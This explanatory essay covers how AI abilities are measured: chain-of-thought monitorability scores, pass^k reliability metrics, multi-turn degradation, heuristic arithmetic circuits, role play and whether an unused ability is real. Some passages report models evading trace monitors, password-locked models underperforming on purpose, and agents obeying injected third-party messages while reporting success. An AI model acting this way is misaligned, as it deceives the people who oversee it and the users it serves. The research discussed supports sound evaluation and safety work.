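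Emmons and colleagues say that high marks don't mean the traces are faithful. In one of their examples, the model works out the triangle correctly in its trace, then rejects the result because of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and calculates 2.92. It still answers 5. The trace gets full marks on both scores because the reasoning needed for the right answer is there for a monitor to read.

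The scores could also miss a hint. Suppose the professor had suggested 7.2%, the right answer to the TV question, and the model adopted it but also wrote out 0.24 × 0.3. The trace would be perfectly legible and have full coverage, even if the professor's suggestion had determined the model's answer. A capable scorer may also fill in gaps that would stop an ordinary reader. And the scores describe how models write by default, so separate tests are needed to show what a model would write if it were trying to avoid detection.

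Results from one model are also weak evidence about the next. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found significant variation between model families, according to Young. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra's monitorability had decreased. The high scores for legibility and coverage come from models released in 2025, so they are not evidence that a newer model is as easy to monitor.

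Emmons and colleagues recommend measuring legibility and coverage before each release, so that developers can see whether a change in training or design has made the traces worse. But they advise against training models to raise the scores. A model could learn to write traces that score well without revealing more about its reasoning, and developers could then no longer rely on the scores to detect when traces get worse.

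## Measuring ability when a model works differently from run to run

Emmons and colleagues scored each trace as the model wrote it on one run. Another run of the same prompt may give a different trace and a different answer, and so may a small change in the circumstances. At least four things can make a model's results vary:

- Sampling draws tokens at random, so identical prompts lead to different answers.
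- The wording of a request, or the conversation before it, affects the response.
- Several internal mechanisms serve one task, and different cases of the task rely on different ones.
- The prompt leads the model to write as a different character, such as a patient tutor or a careless student.

When a model has no single way of doing a task, whether we can still say it has the ability depends on the kind of variation. Each kind needs its own measurement.

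### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. Over eight attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once (pass@8 is 99.999999%), but the chance that all eight succeed, called pass^8, is only 0.9⁸, or about 43%. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where an agent has to get the same kind of request right again and again.

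The estimate uses the same counting argument as pass@k. If c of n attempts succeed, then C(c, k) of the C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Evaluators calculate this for each task and average the results. The estimate for a single task can be very rough. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Any eight of those trials include a success, so the estimate of pass@8 is 100%. Only one of the 45 possible selections of eight contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* takes this to mean that eight users in a row have a 2.2% chance of a good experience, but ten trials are too few to support that conclusion. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. One more success in the ten trials would have raised the pass^8 estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%.

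Both formulas also assume that the order of the attempts doesn't matter. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this holds when earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. For example, an agent that refunds an order on its first attempt can't refund it again on the second, so the evaluator has to reset the shop's records between attempts.

Many users need more than one success but not a perfect record. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) proposes G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a chosen share τ of k attempts succeed. With τ = 0.75 and k = 8, at least six attempts must succeed. A very small τ gives pass@k, and τ = 1 gives pass^k. The table shows results for eight independent attempts.

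| Success rate per attempt | At least one succeeds | At least six succeed | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 92% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 96% | 43% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 32% | 1.7% |

A related score, mG-Pass@k, summarises results for thresholds from half to all of the attempts. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) reports that models' scores on maths benchmarks drop substantially under these stricter measures, but warns that such measures often ignore statistical uncertainty.

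The figures in the table apply to a whole benchmark only if every task is equally hard for the model. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* on a single attempt. If it had had a 61% chance of completing each task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

Two models with nearly the same average can therefore differ greatly in reliability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or granting an employee access to an application. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and a program checked the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, on 57.4%. But Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts for 46.9%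 of tasks (its pass^20), while Kimi did so for only 17.6%.

Kimi completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once. A firm that can check each result, undo failures and try again might do well with Kimi, but one that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised should prefer Astra. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, which was another language model that could word its replies differently each time.

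*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k can hide changes in individual tasks. If an update makes ten tasks reliable and ten others unreliable, the average may stay the same, but customers who depend on the second ten will notice. The paper therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs task by task.

### When the conversation changes the result

Rewording a problem can change a model's answer, as Jiang and Zhai found with a problem about people standing in a line. The history of a conversation can matter much more. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to collect 60 (five hours). In the split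 version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and may not mention the melting until the end.

The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each of 600 instructions, covering tasks such as programming, maths and summarising documents. They compared the original instruction, all the pieces in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation with a simulated user. For each instruction, they calculated two measures besides the average score:

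- Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, so it describes the model's better runs.
- Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, so it describes the gap between good and bad runs.

Spreading the pieces over a conversation lowered average performance by 39%. Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Putting all the pieces in one message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Performance dropped in conversation even though the model could make several attempts, with the conversation ending as soon as it gave a correct answer.

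Laban and colleagues attribute much of the problem to models that guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on the wrong answer. For instance, a model that hasn't been given the detail about the melting might say three hours and base its later replies on that figure.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this. With complete instructions, setting it to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In the split conversations, unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8 points when the simulated user's temperature stayed at 1, and to about 30 when both temperatures were zero. Current models aren't perfectly deterministic even at temperature zero, and small differences early in a conversation can grow.

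Repeating all the information in a final message helped more. On four of the six tasks, it raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1% to 76.6%, about halfway back to the 93.0% it scored with the original instructions. The model scored 90.9% when given the same pieces in one message of a fresh conversation. It could usually do the tasks, but its earlier replies seem to have lowered its scores.

Aptitude and unreliability lose some information when answers are marked only right or wrong. If a model completes one task in two of ten attempts and another in eight, both tasks have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, so readers also need the average. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and the sizes of the effects may not hold for current ones. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to be harder than their simulated ones, because the simulated users always supplied enough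 information in the end.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

A model's average score could fall because it can no longer do some tasks, or because it still can but does them less consistently. To distinguish these possibilities, Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, use a band whose floor is the share of tasks the model completes on every attempt and whose ceiling is the share it completes at least once.

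Their example has ten tasks with four attempts at each. At first, the model completes nine tasks every time and the tenth never. Its pass rate, floor and ceiling are all 90%. The pass rate can then fall to 60%, or 24 of 40 attempts, in several ways:

| What the model loses | Successes out of four | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 4 on six tasks, 0 on four | 60% | 60% |
| Reliability | 3 on six tasks, 2 on three, 0 on one | 0% | 90% |
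| Both | 4 on three tasks, 3 on two, 2 on three, 0 on two | 30% | 80% |

Retrying wouldn't help in the first row, but in the second, a user who could recognise a correct result would eventually complete as many tasks as before.

Lia and Dipta applied the bands to agents that work with simulated apps for email, payments and other everyday uses. They ran each task in a clean environment and in one with up to four hazards:

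- a message from someone other than the user, asking the agent to change the task
- planted text asking for an unrelated action
- a request to change something in an app that the task doesn't involve
- an error that doesn't reveal whether an action went through

When the hazards were combined, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's ceiling fell from 96% to 44%, and the gap between its floor and ceiling grew from 9 to 27 points, so by these measures it lost both ability and reliability. For the weakest model tested with repeated attempts, the gap narrowed from 57 to 31 points, but this was not an improvement, because its ceiling fell and its floor was already low.

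Lia and Dipta describe the tasks that a model no longer completes as lost capability. That fairly describes what the model can do among the hazards, but with the same weights it had completed many of those tasks when the hazards were absent. In some of the failures, the model did competent work on the wrong thing. In the version where the only hazard was a message from someone else asking for a change, when Sol read the message, it acted on it and reported success in 68.5% of runs, though it may have been able to do what the user wanted.

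Four attempts are also too few to show that a model has lost an ability. A model with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail four times in a row 41% of the time. More attempts can widen the band between floor and ceiling but never narrow it, so bands are comparable only if they are based on the same number of attempts.

### Several rules for one sum

Even a steady success rate can come from a mix of methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four pretrained models while they answered arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 without written steps. The models used what the researchers call a bag of heuristics, a large set of simple rules that each apply to some problems, rather than the method taught in schools or a memorised list of answers.

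In the smaller of the two Llama 3 models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, one neuron (a single unit in the network) becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes the model more likely to output numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. When the answer is 158, many simple rules like these each add a little support for it, and together they make it the most likely output. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons they examined in the later layers to rules of this kind.

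They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% to about two-thirds on average, and it didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer. In another model, Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy almost to zero. The models therefore rely heavily on these rules, even though no single rule is essential. Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines partial methods, using separate routes for the size and last digit of a sum.

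This kind of instability shows up more between problems than between runs. Given the same sum, the first forward pass does essentially the same calculation each time, and the random draw comes afterwards. But the model uses different sets of rules for 226 − 68 and 731 − 46, so success on one is weaker evidence about the other than it would be for a person who borrows and carries correctly. When the smaller Llama model got a sum wrong, it usually had enough relevant rules, but they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

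The researchers defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the model. These models also read a number such as 226 as one token, and a model that reads each digit separately might work differently.

### Playing a character

In a 2023 article, *Role play with large language models*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. On their account, the model starts with many possible characters rather than settling on one, and each new reply narrows the range to those that fit the conversation so far.

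In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers the player's questions. If the player regenerates the final reply several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all of them consistent with its earlier answers. It need not have had any particular object in mind.

A character can be less able than the model that plays it. Password-locked models are an extreme case, because they imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains the password. Researchers trained these models to play that role, so the models can't show how much a score would drop if a model were simply instructed to play a careless student.

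A model can't gain an ability by adopting a role. A model told to play a chess grandmaster may sound like one, but it will still lose unless its weights can produce good moves. So if a model succeeds reliably in any role, that is evidence that it has the ability, provided the prompt doesn't supply the answers. A model that fails in one role may only be answering as that character would.

### Whether an unused ability is real

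A model that uses many rules, plays many characters and succeeds on some runs but not others has no single, stable process for doing a task. It is unclear whether such a model can have an ability while nobody is using it, and there are three main answers to this question.

**Only performances are real.** On this view, a model adds when it gives a correct sum, and there is no further fact about whether it can add at other times. Aristotle attributed a similar position to the Megarians, who held that a builder can build only while building. He objected that a builder would then lose the skill at the end of each day and somehow regain it the next morning.

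Repeated trials raise the same difficulty for language models. Astra succeeded on all 20 attempts at nearly half of the business tasks, so anyone who had seen the first 19 could have predicted the last one fairly well. This regularity would be hard to explain if the ability were nothing more than the separate performances. The weights, which stay the same between runs, are an obvious explanation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call performance "at best defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning that later findings can overturn it. Still, a list of performances is a good place to start, because performances are all that evaluators observe directly when they test behaviour.

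**An ability is a profile of how often a model would succeed under stated conditions**, which include the prompt, budget, conversation and role. For example, a model might succeed 95% of the time with written steps, 10% without them and 60% after a confusing conversation. The model doesn't have to use the same process in every run. The definition also covers idle models, because it describes what would happen if someone ran them, and abilities that appear only under unusual conditions.

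The profile doesn't show which conditions matter. Philosophers discuss a similar problem, which they call masked dispositions. A glass packed in foam won't break if someone drops it, but it is still fragile, because it would break without the foam, and removing the foam doesn't change the glass. Similarly, an evaluator can remove a long conversation or an instruction to play a careless student without changing the model's weights, so failure under those conditions doesn't show that the model has lost the ability.

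Training that changes the weights is harder to classify. It might hide an ability, as a password lock does, or remove it, as heat treatment might make glass less fragile. If one demonstration restores the old performance, the training more likely hid the ability. A customer may be unable to remove whatever is hiding an ability. For example, an office assistant has to work with an inbox full of other people's requests, regardless of what it could do without them.

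We couldn't tell how the system works from a perfect profile either, as with the lookup table for two-digit sums. Millière and Buckner describe a conversational version, Ned Block's imaginary machine Blockhead, which looks up every reply in a huge database. They argue that language models aren't literally Blockheads, because the models produce new text and can memorise only a limited amount.

**An ability requires a mechanism that persists when unused.** Millière and Buckner describe a mechanism as an organised system of components whose activities and interactions produce a phenomenon. In a language model, the mechanism is usually a circuit. Such a mechanism is a reason to expect future success, including on untested problems.

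This answer can be strict or lenient, depending on what counts as one mechanism. If addition requires a single general procedure, the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied can't add, no matter how many sums they get right. That seems too strict, because the models' rules are stable parts of the network that work together. If a collection of rules counts as one mechanism, these models have one for many small sums, though it may not extend to larger numbers.

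A model needs more than a mechanism to have an ability, because an adding circuit that no prompt could activate would be useless. Researchers also understand the circuits for adding two numbers far better than whatever lets a model process a refund. An evaluator who insisted on finding the mechanism would have to suspend judgement on most abilities indefinitely.

The profile is the best basis for an everyday claim about what a model can do. It still needs Harding and Sharadin's condition about trying, which excludes prompts that supply the answer. Evidence about the mechanism is most valuable when someone wants to generalize beyond the tested conditions or claim that the model reasons in a particular way.

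Better data won't end disputes about such claims. Millière and Buckner argue that researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same system because they start from different assumptions about what reasoning or understanding is. They also warn against the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens, and so can't reason, because its developers first trained it to do that. It would be a similar mistake to say a model can't do arithmetic because it only applies heuristics, or can't write good code because it only plays the role of a programmer.

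### People vary too

Few people would meet a standard of ability that required them to use one method and succeed every time. A basketball player who makes 90% of her free throws will make eight in a row only 43% of the time, but she clearly has the ability to make free throws. Robert Siegler found in the 1980s that young children add in several ways, such as counting up from the larger number, recalling the answer and guessing. Most people would still say that a child who switches between counting and recall can add.

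People are also poor at reporting why they did something. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but gave other reasons for their choice. When the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all of them said no. A model can similarly misdescribe how it does arithmetic, and a wrong explanation doesn't show that the person or the model lacks the ability.

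Colleagues usually know when a person is tired or distracted, while a model's mistakes may depend on details of a conversation that nobody would think to check. A company can also run thousands of copies of one model, so a weakness that would affect one employee's work can affect every copy at once. These are good reasons to demand more reliability before deploying a model, but not to deny that it has an ability we would readily credit to a person with the same record.

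### Which claims survive

Some claims about a model's ability hold up despite each kind of instability, while others need more evidence:

| Source of variation | A claim that can survive | A claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The model succeeds in about 70% of attempts at this task | It will succeed next time |
| Wording and history | It can do the task when one message contains all the details | It can do the task at the end of a long conversation |
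| Several mechanisms | It answers most sums in the tested range correctly | It follows one general method that will work for larger numbers |
| Different roles | It can write the program under at least one ordinary prompt | It will write equally good programs in every role |

Claims of near-perfect reliability need the most testing. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is at least 99%, an evaluator would need about 300 independent runs with no failures, and the result would apply only to the conditions tested.
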